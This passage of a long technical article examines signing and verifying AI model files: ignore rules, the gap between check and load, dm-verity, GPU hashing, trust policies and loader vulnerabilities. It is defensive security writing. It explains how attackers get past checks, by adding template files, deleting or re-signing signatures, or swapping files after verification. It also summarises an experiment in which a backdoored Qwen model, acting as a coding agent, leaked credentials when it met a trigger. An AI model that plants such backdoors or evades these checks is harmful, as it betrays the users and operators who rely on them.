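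The whole-file digest is the better choice for a load gate, a check that must pass before a program may load a model. It rejects the attacker's copy, but it also rejects the corrected file until the developer signs it. Tensor digests are still useful after a failure because they show whether the weights have changed or only the metadata.

### Harmless edits and ignore rules

When a signature covers every file in the model's folder, any change makes the check fail, even if a colleague only adds a note or corrects the README, the page of documentation that comes with most models. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to make sure, before verifying, that they have not added, removed or modified any files. False alarms can also weaken security, because people who see many of them may start to load models despite a failed check.

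Normalizing a file before hashing it can reduce false alarms, because changes in layout then do not affect the digest. Arif and colleagues propose a defence that does this and compares the wrapper with a trusted digest each time it runs. They remove comments and reduce repeated spaces to one. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose how much to remove, because removing too little blocks harmless edits and removing too much may let meaningful changes through.

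Their own rule is probably too loose for Python, where indentation determines which block a line belongs to. Moving a line from an inner block to an outer one can change what the program does, yet the two versions may be identical after normalization. Spaces can also matter in a chat template, because the template may copy them into the prompt. Hashing the exact bytes avoids having to decide which changes are meaningful.

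The other option is to leave certain files out of the signature. Sigstore's signing library does this by default for git's own files, which aren't needed to run a model. The signer can exclude other paths too, and Sigstore's documentation has an example that excludes README.md.

According to the documentation, ignored files are those that do not affect the model's behaviour or that the developer will not distribute. A README meets the first condition because the loader does not read it, but people may copy commands from it to install software or run the model. An attacker who can edit an unsigned README could replace one of those commands. Signing the README is safer, even though the developer then has to issue a new signature after every correction.

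Ignoring a whole directory is riskier than ignoring a single file, because the library skips everything inside the directory, including files added after the model was signed. If the loader reads anything from that directory, an attacker can change the model's behaviour without causing the check to fail.

### Files added after signing

An added file can be as dangerous as a modified one, because many loaders search a directory for files with particular names. Transformers, for example, uses a separate chat template file, if it finds one, instead of the template in the tokenizer's configuration. An attacker could therefore override the template by adding a file, without changing any signed file.

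The signing library's default check would catch the new file unless the user had turned on the option to ignore unsigned files. If other files have to stay in the same directory, the user can copy only the signed ones to an empty directory, verify that copy and load the model from there.

A strict rule against added files is harder to keep when a model has attestations, which are separately signed records of things such as test results. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that producers publish at least one attestation with each model, but others may arrive months after release, and each new file would invalidate a signature over the whole directory.

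Sigstore's developers discuss this problem in issue #586 of the signing library's GitHub repository. In response, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, a draft change by ralphbean, would by default ignore files whose names end in .sig or .sigstore.json and a file named claims.jsonl. A command-line option would restore the stricter behaviour.

The proposal would prevent many false alarms, but it identifies attestations only by their file names. Anyone could give another kind of file a name ending in .sig, and the model's signature would not cover it. The risk is small as long as loaders never read such files, but it would become serious if a release included code that opened them.

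A developer can stop anyone from quietly deleting an unfavourable test result that exists at release by listing it in the manifest under a name that the ignore rules do not match. This does not work for records added after release, so users who need such a record still have to refuse models that lack it.

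## Where between download and memory should the signature be checked?

A signature check cannot detect changes made after it runs, so checking later leaves an attacker fewer opportunities to alter the weights. However, the program then has to hash the weights every time the model loads, which can take minutes for a large model.

### Five places for the check

The table lists the places where the signature can be checked, in order from the hub to memory. The last place has two rows because checking disk reads and checking GPU memory detect different changes.

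| Place | What it adds | Later changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub | Detects changes made before or during the upload | Changes on the hub's servers, in transit or on the user's disk |
| After download | Detects changes at the hub and in transit | Changes to the stored copy |
| Before a service starts | Detects changes to the stored copy since the download | A file replaced between the check and loading |
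| Inside the loader | Detects a replaced file, if the loader uses the same bytes that it hashed | Changes in memory, and changes on disk if the loader reads the file again |
| On every disk read | Detects changes on disk for as long as the service runs | Changes in memory |
| In GPU memory | Detects changes to the weights on their way to the GPU | Changes to the weights after the check |

A check at the hub protects many people at once, because the hub can reject an upload with an invalid signature before anyone downloads it. But users must then trust the hub's report of the result. An attacker who controls the hub's servers can replace the file and leave the "verified" mark on its page.

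Checking the signature right after download adds the least work, since the program can hash the data as it arrives. This is probably enough for someone who downloads a model to a laptop and runs it straight away. A company that keeps the model on a shared disk for months also needs a later check, but the early one still stops a bad file before the company copies it to hundreds of servers.

### The check-to-use gap

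Even a check immediately before loading leaves a gap. Suppose a server verifies a 140 GB model at 2 GB per second and then starts a separate program to load it:

- **09:00:00** The verification program opens the weights file and starts hashing.
- **09:01:10** It finishes, finds that every digest matches the manifest, and reports success.
- **09:01:12** Someone with write access to the disk puts an altered file at the same path.
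- **09:01:15** The loader opens that path and reads the altered weights.

Both programs worked as designed and the log records a successful check, but the service is running weights that nobody signed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

In this example, the gap for the start of the file is over a minute, not just the five seconds between the end of the check and the start of loading. The program hashed the first gigabyte in the first half second, so the check would miss a change to that gigabyte at 09:00:30. The gap grows with the size of the model.

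Slow checks can also lengthen the gap. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that long verification times lead operators to save and reuse the result. If someone then changes the file, the saved result is out of date, but the operator may keep relying on it for weeks.

To exploit the gap between checking the signature and loading the weights, an attacker has to be able to write to the disk during that time. On a personal computer, malware with that access could often replace the loader or the verification program instead, so closing the gap would gain little. Closing it matters more when different people control the storage and run the server, as with a network disk that several teams can write to or a machine rented from a cloud provider.

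### Read-only storage and single reads

One remedy is to stop anyone from changing the files. The operator can copy the model to a directory that only one account can write to, verify the copy, and give the loader read-only access. But a read-only setting on one server doesn't prevent changes by other machines with write access to the same network disk, or by whoever administers the storage.

The loader can instead read the file into its own memory, hash that copy, and build the model from it. Replacing the file on disk then has no effect. The loader can also work in pieces, hashing each piece as it is loaded, as long as nothing uses the weights until the last digest has matched. With a pickle file, the loader has to finish the check before interpreting any of the contents, because interpreting them can run code.

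Keeping the file open between the check and loading gives only partial protection. On Linux, a program with a file open continues to read the original even if someone puts a different file at its path, but it will also read any changes that someone writes into the original.

### Memory-mapped files

Many loaders map the file instead of copying it. The operating system makes the file appear as a range of memory addresses and reads each page (usually 4 KiB) from disk when the program first uses it. llama.cpp does this by default with GGUF files. A mapped model starts quickly, and several processes can share one copy in memory.

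Mapping the weights file into memory makes it hard to ensure that the bytes the loader hashes are the ones the model uses. When memory runs short, the operating system can discard a mapped page and later reread it from the file. If the file has changed in the meantime, the model uses new contents that the loader never hashed. A process on the same machine can also change the model without any rereading, because a write to the file normally alters the cached page that the loader has mapped. Locking the pages in memory prevents them from being discarded and reread, but it doesn't prevent a write from altering them.

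If the model runs on a GPU, the loader needs the mapping only until it has copied the weights across. It can read each piece into a private buffer, hash it there and send it to the GPU from the same buffer. A model that runs on the CPU may use the mapping for as long as it runs. The loader could copy everything into ordinary memory first, but it would lose the quick start and the sharing that the mapping provides. To keep those advantages safely, the operator needs storage that nobody else can change or a system that checks every read.

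### Sigstore's Kubernetes operator

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a group of servers, called a cluster. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs, and a pod is a group of containers that run together. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model-validation operator, an add-on that checks a model before a pod's main program starts. The procedure is:

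1. A team signs the model and copies it, with the signature, to a storage volume that the cluster can reach.
2. An administrator installs the operator and creates a ModelValidation resource. This is a configuration record with the paths of the model and signature, and the key, certificate or Sigstore identity to accept.
3. A developer adds a particular label to the description of each pod that will use the model.
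4. When someone creates a pod, Kubernetes passes the request to the operator's webhook, a service that can edit such requests. If the pod has the label, the webhook adds an init container, which has to finish successfully before the main containers can start.
5. The init container opens the volume and runs Sigstore's verification program on the model.
6. If verification succeeds, the main container starts and loads the model. If it fails, the main container does not start.

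The developer doesn't have to modify the program that serves the model, which makes the operator easy to add to an existing system.

Sigstore introduced the operator at version 1.0.1 and described it as alpha software. Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer components and version numbers* lists operator version 1.1.1 in release 1.4 of its signing product. Red Hat (2026) issued an update on August 5, 2026, in release 1.4.3, and still classed the operator as a Technology Preview. According to the *Administration Guide*, Red Hat does not recommend Technology Preview features for production use.

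The operator checks only pods that have the label. Anyone allowed to create pods can leave it out, and the pod will then start with whatever model is on the volume. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes next creates that pod. An administrator who wants every model checked therefore needs a separate Kubernetes rule that rejects pods without the label.

The label has also changed. In the early version its value was "true", and each namespace (a division of the cluster) could have only one ModelValidation resource. The label that Red Hat documents has a different key, and its value is the name of the resource to apply, which should allow several resources in one namespace. A pod that still has the old label would presumably start unchecked after an upgrade. Administrators need to control who can create these resources, because a user could otherwise create one that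 accepts the user's own signature and name it in the pod's label.

Sigstore's claim that the init container ensures "that only verified models are ever executed" is too strong even for pods with the label, because the main container reads the volume after the init container does. In Sigstore's example, the volume is not mounted read-only in the main container, and other pods may also be able to write to it. If the main program crashes, Kubernetes can restart its container without running the init container again, so the program may reload the model days after the only check.

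The version that Red Hat documents can repeat the check while the pod runs, and the example configuration does so every 10 minutes. This would detect a file that someone replaced after startup, but possibly only after the program had loaded it. It would miss a file that someone replaced and restored between two checks. Repeated checks also take considerable time, since hashing a 140 GB model at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, or about 12% of every 10-minute interval.

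Sigstore plans to move the check earlier, so that Kubernetes can reject a pod before accepting it into the cluster. It is considering models packaged for container registries, whose signed manifests could be checked without downloading the weights. Startup would be faster, but the check would establish only that the manifest's list of digests is genuine. The software that later fetches the weights would still have to compare them with that list.

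### Merkle trees

To check one page without reading the rest of the file, a program needs a different kind of digest. Checking an ordinary SHA-256 digest of a 140 GB file requires hashing all 140 GB.

A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one part of a file against a digest of the whole. Suppose a file has four blocks, B₁ to B₄, and H is a hash function. The signer computes:

- a digest of each block, hᵢ = H(Bᵢ)
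- a digest of each pair, h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- the root hash, r = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To check B₃, a program needs only that block, the stored digests h₄ and h₁₂, and the root hash r. It hashes B₃ to get h₃, combines this with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with r. Only r has to come from a trusted source, because an attacker who changes B₃ and the stored digests cannot make them produce r without breaking the hash function.

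### Disk checks with dm-verity

The Linux kernel component dm-verity uses a Merkle tree to check data as it is read from a disk. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect changes to the system partition, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on protected servers. When a program reads a file, dm-verity hashes each block that the read requires and follows the tree up to the root hash. If the hashes do not match, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

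Instead of pairs, dm-verity normally combines 128 digests at a time, because 128 digests of 32 bytes fill one 4 KiB block. For a 140 GB model, the file has

140,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million blocks,

and their digests take up 34.2 million × 32 bytes, or about 1.1 GB. The tree above the data then has four levels:

| Level | Number of 4 KiB hash blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 (digests of the data) | 267,029 |
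| 2 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 |

The root hash is the digest of the single block at level 4. The bottom level takes up nearly all of the tree's storage, and the whole tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the model. Tinfoil measured the same overhead. Its explanation of Merkle trees describes hashing in pairs, but a tree of pairs would need 26 levels and about 2.2 GB for this model.

Checking one data block from scratch means hashing five 4 KiB blocks: the data block itself and one hash block at each of the four levels. Most reads need less work because the kernel can keep hash blocks it has already checked. One hash block at the bottom level covers 128 data blocks (512 KiB), so a loader that reads the file in order will use it 128 times in a row.

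dm-verity also solves the problem with memory-mapped files. If the operating system discards a page and later rereads it, dm-verity checks it again before the program can use it. The disk has to be read-only, so any update to the model needs a new hash tree and root hash.

dm-verity does not identify who produced the data. It compares the disk with whatever root hash the system received at startup, and an administrator could supply the root hash of an altered model. Linux can be configured to require a signature on the root hash, which would connect the check on each read to a signer. Tinfoil protects the root hash in another way, with secure hardware.

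### Tinfoil's deployment

Tinfoil runs models in secure enclaves, in this case virtual machines whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the server, including the hypervisor (the program that manages the virtual machines). When an enclave starts, the hardware measures the software in it and signs a report of the result, called an attestation. Customers can check the attestation to find out what software is running.

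However, the attestation describes the enclave at startup, and the model server loads the weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil deals with this by including the root hash in what the hardware measures. Its open-source tool, Modelwrap, works in three stages:

1. It downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums, and puts them in a read-only disk image. It then builds the Merkle tree and computes the root hash.
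2. Tinfoil adds the root hash to the kernel command line, the settings that the kernel receives at startup. The hardware measures these settings, so the attestation covers the root hash.
3. When the model server reads the weights, dm-verity checks each block against that root hash.

A customer who trusts the processor's maker and the measured software can conclude that the server cannot read any other weights from that disk. The disk image also contains the model's configuration and tokenizer, so the same check covers them.

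Tinfoil's *Model weights* explains that anyone can check Tinfoil's root hash for a public model by downloading the same version, running Modelwrap and comparing the results. The root hash depends on how Modelwrap arranges files in the disk image, so Tinfoil publishes numbered, fixed specifications for the layout. A rebuild with the same specification gives the same root hash. With a private model, customers can tell that the weights have not changed from one day to the next, but they cannot rebuild the image to find out which weights it contains.

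Tinfoil decided that signing the model files was not enough, because a malicious hypervisor could change the disk after the signature check. That is a fair objection to a single check at startup, but Modelwrap's procedure does not verify a developer's signature at all. If an attacker replaced a model on Hugging Face along with its checksums, Modelwrap would package the replacement, and every later read would pass verification. Tinfoil could prevent this by verifying the developer's signature, if the model has one, before building the image.

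Tinfoil built images for three models, from 549 MB to 554 GB. Building the image for the largest, Kimi K2, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but the company has to do this only once per version. Checking reads with dm-verity made loading take about 80% longer on a fast solid-state drive when none of the data was already in memory. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed or protects them.

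### Hashing weights on the GPU

The last chance to check the weights before using them is after they arrive in GPU memory. Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi, checks them there, partly because of GPUDirect, an Nvidia technology that can move data from storage to the GPU without passing through the CPU's memory. Verifying the weights on the CPU would force them to take the slower route through that memory.

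SHA-256 normally processes a file in sequence, which makes poor use of a GPU's thousands of small processing units. Sentry therefore divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. It also offers lattice hashing, which adds the block digests together instead of hashing them in pairs. Addition gives the same result in any order, so the GPU can add the digests of small layers to the total while still working on large ones. Sentry includes each block's position in its digest to stop an attacker from rearranging blocks.

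PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory. Sentry can gather them into one continuous copy before hashing, but this doubles the memory needed. Its in-place method instead uses a table of addresses to find each layer. For GPT2-XL, a model of 8,623 MB, this method needed only 54 MB of extra memory. It was also the fastest in most tests.

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, while saving the model to disk took 34 seconds. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory and a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX CPU. The baseline was Sigstore's method with Python's standard hashing library.

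Sentry's largest speedup with a Merkle tree was 269 times, for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, which most model signatures use, the speedup on the same GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The baseline also hashes the model sequentially, so most of the CPU's 64 cores would have been idle. A CPU program that hashed blocks in parallel would probably close much of the remaining gap. The 269-fold figure is a good measure of the GPU's SHA-3 performance, but a typical user would gain far less.

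GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A 140 GB model would not fit on the GPU in these tests, so several GPUs would each have to hash part of it.

A check in GPU memory also covers less than a whole-artifact signature. Sentry hashes the weights after PyTorch has loaded them, so it does not cover the tokenizer or chat template. If the loader converts the weights to a different number format, the digest will not match unless the signer hashed the converted version. If the weights came from a pickle file, code in the file could run before Sentry computes a digest. Someone who uses this kind of check still needs to verify the files before loading them.

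### Protecting the GPU check

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system for Intel GPUs. They argue that earlier work on GPU signing left the computation unprotected, so an attacker who can interfere with the GPU or its connection to the CPU could alter the model or the signing process. This objection applies to Sentry, which copies the private signing key into GPU memory and assumes that the machines that sign and verify are secure.

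The paper proposes putting the CPU and GPU inside one protected area. Intel TDX already protects virtual machines from the hypervisor, and an extension called TDX Connect is meant to include GPUs. Hashing and running the model on the same protected GPU would leave an attacker no unprotected step between the two. But the paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features that depend on TDX Connect. The version for existing hardware has the same weakness that the paper criticizes in earlier work.

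The paper's code does not close the check-to-use gap either. Its example loader reads the weights file and sends the data to the GPU for hashing. It then gives the file's path to PyTorch, which opens the file again and loads it into CPU memory. Someone could replace the file between the two reads, as in the timeline above. The example also marks the model as verified before comparing its digest with anything, and checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys.

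Models that are too large for one GPU pose a further problem. The proposed method loads a piece, hashes it, frees the memory and goes on to the next piece. By the end, most of the hashed bytes are no longer on the GPU, so the loader has to fetch them again to run the model. The paper also proposes dividing the model among several GPUs, which avoids this problem if each GPU keeps the part it has checked.

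### How long does hashing take?

Hashing time depends mainly on the hash function and on how many processor cores share the work. Gan and Ghodsi's slowest CPU result, 8,623 MB in 26 seconds, is about 0.33 GB per second. At that speed, a 140 GB model would take about 7 minutes. SHA-256 is usually faster on a modern CPU, and at 2 GB per second the same model would take 70 seconds.

Spoczynski and Melara give two different estimates of how long SHA-256 takes on a CPU. They write that hashing a 100 GB model can take several minutes, but also that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours. The second estimate works out to 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB, which is probably closer to what a recent processor can do.

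According to the paper, a GPU should reduce the time for 100 GB from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere it claims less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure is possible only for data already in GPU memory. The paper lists the connection between the CPU and GPU at 32 GB per second, so moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds and moving 140 GB more than 4 seconds.

Storage is often slower still. A solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second needs 20 seconds to deliver 140 GB, and four CPU cores that each hash 2 GB per second could keep up. A loader that hashed the data as it arrived would finish the check almost as soon as the last read ended, without using the GPU. Sigstore's signing library can already hash several shards at once, but it runs as a separate program, so it has to read the files before the loader does.

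Even a 70-second check matters little on a server that loads a model once a week. The delay is harder to accept for a service that starts new copies of a model whenever traffic rises, because users wait while each copy loads. Such a service has the most to gain from hashing during loading, or from dm-verity, which checks only the blocks that the loader reads.

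## What can a loader guarantee about a file the user supplies?

Without information from outside the file, a loader can guarantee little more than that it loaded particular bytes, whose digest it can report. A company that deploys IBM's signed Granite model knows which signer to expect, but a loader that opens a file from the user's own disk often has no such information. The file could be an official release, an altered copy, or a model the user has just trained.

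### Why loaders accept any path

Many people load models that have no developer's signature. Ollama is a popular program that runs models locally, and its guide *Importing a Model* covers several such cases. The user writes a short text file called a Modelfile, with a FROM line that gives the path of a GGUF file or a directory of safetensors weights. The weights might come from a fine-tuning tool such as Unsloth or MLX, from a script that converts safetensors to GGUF, or from a hub. Another line can add an adapter from a different path.

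The original developer's signature does not cover a fine-tuned or converted file. Only the user could sign it, and few people would bother to sign a model they made themselves and run on the same computer.

Other users load models from disk because they cannot download them at run time. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Load a cached custom model in offline mode*, one user explains that a cluster's compute nodes have no internet access. One workaround in the thread is to load the model on a connected machine and save it with Transformers' saving function. That function writes new files instead of copying the originals, so the developer's signature may not match them. A user who wants to verify a model offline should copy the original files together with the signature. The verification program can then check the log proof in the bundle without contacting Rekor, if it has a saved copy of Sigstore's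 trust root.

### What current loaders check

llama.cpp leaves verification to the user. In llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, the maintainers tell users to confirm that the hash of any downloaded file matches a known-good value. This advice appears only in a list for people who cannot isolate the model or who have to expose it to an untrusted network. For untrusted models in general, the maintainers recommend a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, which limits what the program can reach on the rest of the computer. They also state that none of these topics count as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, so they would presumably not treat the lack of an automatic hash check as a security bug.

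Ollama stores an imported model in layers and names each layer by its SHA-256 digest. These digests could reveal later damage to the stored copy, but Ollama computes them from whatever file the user supplies, so the digests alone can't show whether that file had already been altered. The import guide has no step for verifying a signature. People who publish models on Ollama's website register a public key with their account, but the guide presents this only as part of uploading. Users download a model with a single command that doesn't name a signer.

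vLLM is an inference engine for serving a model to many users at once. vLLM's *Security* page covers networks, access keys and caches in detail, but includes no signature or checksum check for the weights. It does warn that vLLM loads its cache directories "without cryptographic integrity verification", including file formats that can run code. The caches hold files such as compiled GPU programs, which vLLM creates on the operator's own machine, so a model developer's signature could not cover them. An operator who verifies the model but lets other users write to the cache is still open to attack.

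vLLM can also receive weights after it starts. Its server accepts a command to update the weights, and this command does not require the access key even when the operator has set one. Loading adapters into a running server is off by default, and vLLM's documentation warns operators not to enable it where untrusted clients can connect. A signature check at startup covers neither route. The operator has to block these commands separately, for example with a proxy that lets through only the requests that users need.

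Transformers can load a model from Hugging Face's hub or from a local directory. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the usual loading function chooses safetensors weights if they are available. This makes the weights file less likely to run code, but it does not establish who made the file. Users can also run a command in Hugging Face's command-line tool to compare local files with the checksums on the hub. The comparison detects changes on the user's disk but not a replacement on the hub, and a private fine-tune has no checksums there.

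NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for serving models, does more automatically. According to NVIDIA, it verifies the checksums of the files it downloads, but the user has to verify the signature separately. To do this, the user looks up which version of the model the container uses, downloads that version and its signature from NVIDIA's catalog, and runs the OMS verification program. This verifies the new download, not the copy that the container loads, so the user has to rely on NIM's checksums to know that the two match. The container can start even if nobody has verified a signature.

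NVIDIA signs every model in its catalog, including models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A valid signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but the user still relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta.

Thistle, which makes update software for embedded devices, documents a stricter approach. Before loading a model, its Python module runs a verification program on the model and its detached signature, and raises an error that stops the application if verification fails. Thistle can be this strict because the device's maker supplies every model, so there is always an expected signer.

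Thistle's claim that the device "never loads a tampered or unauthorized model" is too strong. The module checks the file and then passes its path to the loader, so the file could be changed between the check and the load. The module also protects only applications that call it, so a programmer can skip the check by calling the ordinary loading function directly.

### Five files and three trust policies

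A trust policy is the rule that determines which signers a loader accepts and what it does with unsigned files. Consider three possible policies:

- **Check if a signature is present.** The loader verifies any signature it finds, whoever made it. It loads unsigned files, perhaps with a warning.
- **Require a listed signer.** The loader refuses any file that lacks a valid signature from someone on the user's list.
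- **Record the digest at first use.** The loader ignores signatures. When it first loads a model under a given name, it saves the digest, and from then on it refuses any file under that name with a different digest.

The table shows how each policy treats five files. The original developer is on the user's list of signers. The attacker can change anything in the model's folder, but not the loader, the list of signers or the saved digests.

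| File | Check if a signature is present | Require a listed signer | Record the digest at first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, signed by the developer | Loads | Loads | Loads, unless an altered copy loaded first |
| Altered, with its old signature | Refused | Refused | Refused if the intact file loaded first |
| Altered, signature deleted | **Loads** | Refused | Refused if the intact file loaded first |
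| Altered, re-signed by the attacker | **Loads** | Refused | Refused if the intact file loaded first |
| The user's own unsigned fine-tune | Loads | Refused until the user signs it | Loads under a new name |

Under both policies that use signatures, the loader rejects an altered file that still has its old signature, but the attacker has no reason to keep that signature. If the attacker deletes it, a loader that checks signatures only when they are present treats the altered model as an ordinary unsigned file.

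A loader that uses only the file and its signature cannot distinguish the altered model f′ from the user's fine-tune g, even with a better signature algorithm. Both files are unsigned and contain weights the loader has never encountered before. If it accepts g without a signature, it must also accept f′.

To treat a user's own fine-tune differently from an attacker's file, the loader needs information that the attacker cannot change, such as the name of an expected signer or a digest it saved earlier. A warning about unsigned files is a weak substitute because people who often run their own fine-tunes will see it every time and learn to ignore it.

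Re-signing the altered file takes more work but can mislead the user more, because a loader that accepts any signer may report that verification succeeded instead of printing a warning.

IBM's instructions for Granite require a listed signer, but this requirement applies only if the user runs the verification command before loading the model. IBM also describes model signing as experimental.

A longer list of trusted developers gives weaker protection. If a user lists 20 developers and the loader accepts a signature from any of them on any file, someone who steals one developer's key can replace all the others' models too. The loader can prevent this by linking each model name to a single signer. The name has to come from the user or an administrator, because an attacker can write any name into the file's own metadata.

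The main difficulty with requiring a listed signer is the user's own fine-tune. The user can create a key, add it to the list and sign the fine-tune, but has to sign again after every change. The user also has to protect the key, since malware that can use it can sign altered models as the user.

Recording digests at first use avoids this work. SSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, takes the same approach. It saves a server's key on the first connection and warns if the key changes. For a model, the saved digest reveals any later change to the stored copy, whether or not anyone signed it. But if the attacker's copy arrives first, the loader saves the wrong digest and will later refuse the genuine file. A legitimate update also has a new digest, so the loader cannot tell it from an attack without the developer's signature.

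A loader could combine the last two policies. For each model name, it would save the digest and the signer, if there was one. If it verified an IBM signature on a model last month, it would refuse an unsigned replacement today but accept an update signed by IBM. For a file with no known signer, it would prompt the user once to approve it and then accept only that exact digest. The user could run any fine-tune this way without admitting other unsigned files.

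### A signature without a key

cochranblock's *nanosign.rs*, part of a small Rust library called any-gpu, is a simple example of what can go wrong when a loader accepts unsigned files. It is not typical of model signing, and its "signature" has no key. To sign a file, the library computes the BLAKE3 hash of the contents and appends 36 bytes to the file, consisting of the letters NSIG and the 32-byte hash. This is a checksum rather than a digital signature, because anyone can compute it.

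When the library loads a file, it looks for the letters NSIG at the start of the last 36 bytes. If it finds them, it hashes everything before them and compares the result with the stored hash. It loads the file if the hashes match and otherwise stops with an error. If the letters are missing, the library prints a warning that the file is unsigned and loads it anyway. One of the library's tests confirms this.

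The check catches most accidental damage to the weights. Someone who alters the file deliberately can remove the appended bytes, so that the library only gives a warning, or compute a new hash, so that it reports the file as verified. Accidental damage to the letters NSIG can also go undetected, because the library then treats the file as unsigned and returns all of it, including the 36 bytes that do not belong to the model.

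To resist tampering, the library would need to replace its unkeyed hash with a real signature, because an attacker could compute a new hash for an altered file. It would also need to refuse unsigned files, since an attacker could otherwise delete the signature.

The library avoids the check-to-use gap because it returns the same bytes it checked. However, it makes a second copy of them in memory, so a 140 GB model would briefly need about 280 GB.

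### Verify before parsing

Before a loader can use a model, it has to parse the file. The metadata in a GGUF file includes the number of tensors and their shapes and types, which the loader uses to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. If it accepts a false value, it may read or write outside the memory it reserved. Such memory-safety bugs often crash the program and sometimes let an attacker run code.

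Researchers have found several such bugs in llama.cpp. *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the oss-security mailing list in May, reports multiple flaws in the C++ and Python code that reads GGUF files and rates the most serious as critical. kpanuragh's *llamacpp-gguf-loader-pocs* provides two malformed GGUF files, of 288 and 704 bytes, that crash llama.cpp when it loads them. One makes llama.cpp write outside the memory it reserved, and the other makes it read outside that memory. Neither file contains a program, and neither needs a prompt to trigger the crash.

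*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, five of which were still unpatched on June 1, 2026. The researchers, who work for the security company Cyera, list GGUF metadata as one of three places where the code needs particular care. Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All build on llama.cpp, so a bug there can affect users who have never heard of llama.cpp.

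Verifying model files would not prevent all ten vulnerabilities. The two with the highest severity scores are in llama.cpp's server, which can free a model's memory while a request is still using it, even if the model is correctly signed.

The loader should treat the file as plain bytes until verification has succeeded. If it parses the file first, a malformed file may trigger a bug that lets an attacker take control of the program before it checks the signature. The attacker could then skip the check or make it report success. With a detached signature, the verification program has to parse only the signature bundle. An attacker may have written that too, but it is a small JSON file and probably much easier to parse safely.

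The configuration needs the same treatment as the weights. In Transformers, the user gives or refuses permission to run a release's Python code with a setting called trust_remote_code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call the execution of untrusted code during loading a critical security concern for model hubs. Turning the setting off has not always been enough:

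- Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, reports that Pluto Security found a way for a configuration file to run code in Transformers 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, even with the setting off.
- vLLM loaded some code from model directories without checking the setting, from version 0.10.1 until a fix in 0.14.0. According to Intruder, a security company, this affected local directories as well as downloads, and the code ran when the server started.
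- Two of vLLM's own files turned the setting on regardless of the user's choice, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Version 0.18.0 fixed this.

A load-time check that required a trusted signature covering the whole model release, not just the weights, would have stopped an outsider's altered files before they reached any of this code.

CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports that Transformers 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 could download a Python file from a model's repository and save it before asking the user for permission. If the user refused, the library did not run the file but left it in its cache, where a later load of a trusted model might use it. It is safer for a loader to get the user's decision before it downloads or saves anything.

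### Safe formats and scanners

If a user decides to run an unsigned file, the loader can still limit what the file can do. A loader that accepts only safetensors weights removes the risk that the weights file contains executable instructions. It can also confirm that the sizes in the header match the file's length. Both measures work without knowing who made the model, so they apply to a stranger's upload as well as the user's own fine-tune. Neither measure shows whether someone has altered the weights or covers Python code elsewhere in the release.

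Scanners search model files for signs of malware, such as suspicious function calls in a pickle file. They are useful for older formats, but they can miss code that their developers did not anticipate. F5 Labs, in research quoted by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, advises against treating a hub's scans as a guarantee of safety. Converting a pickle file to safetensors in a sandbox is better where possible.

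Neither approach is likely to find harmful behaviour in the weights themselves. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the company ran the model as a coding agent, it leaked the project's credentials after encountering the trigger. Comparing the model's digests with Alibaba's originals would have revealed the change. Without an original for comparison, the altered model would pass a loader's format checks.

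llama.cpp's maintainers recommend sandboxes partly because they know of no reliable way to detect malicious models. A sandbox can keep a model away from the user's other files, but it gives less protection when the model controls an agent that needs credentials to do its work. The user then has to limit what those credentials allow.

### Who controls the machine?

A signature check at load time protects only users who want it to work, because anyone who wants to load a different model can replace the loader. llama.cpp, vLLM and Transformers are open source, so a user can remove the check and rebuild the program. A less technical user can add a new key to the trusted list or open the same weights with another program. Signing does not encrypt the weights, so any program that supports the format can read them.

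For this reason, a developer cannot use signatures to make people run only the version with its safety training. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper on open-weight models that organizations with the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable".

An employer can use a load gate to restrict which models its staff can load if it controls their computers and stops them from installing another loader, since a check in one program does not affect the others. Similarly, a device maker can lock a device to run only approved software. In both cases, the restriction depends on control of the machine, and the signature only identifies which models to allow.

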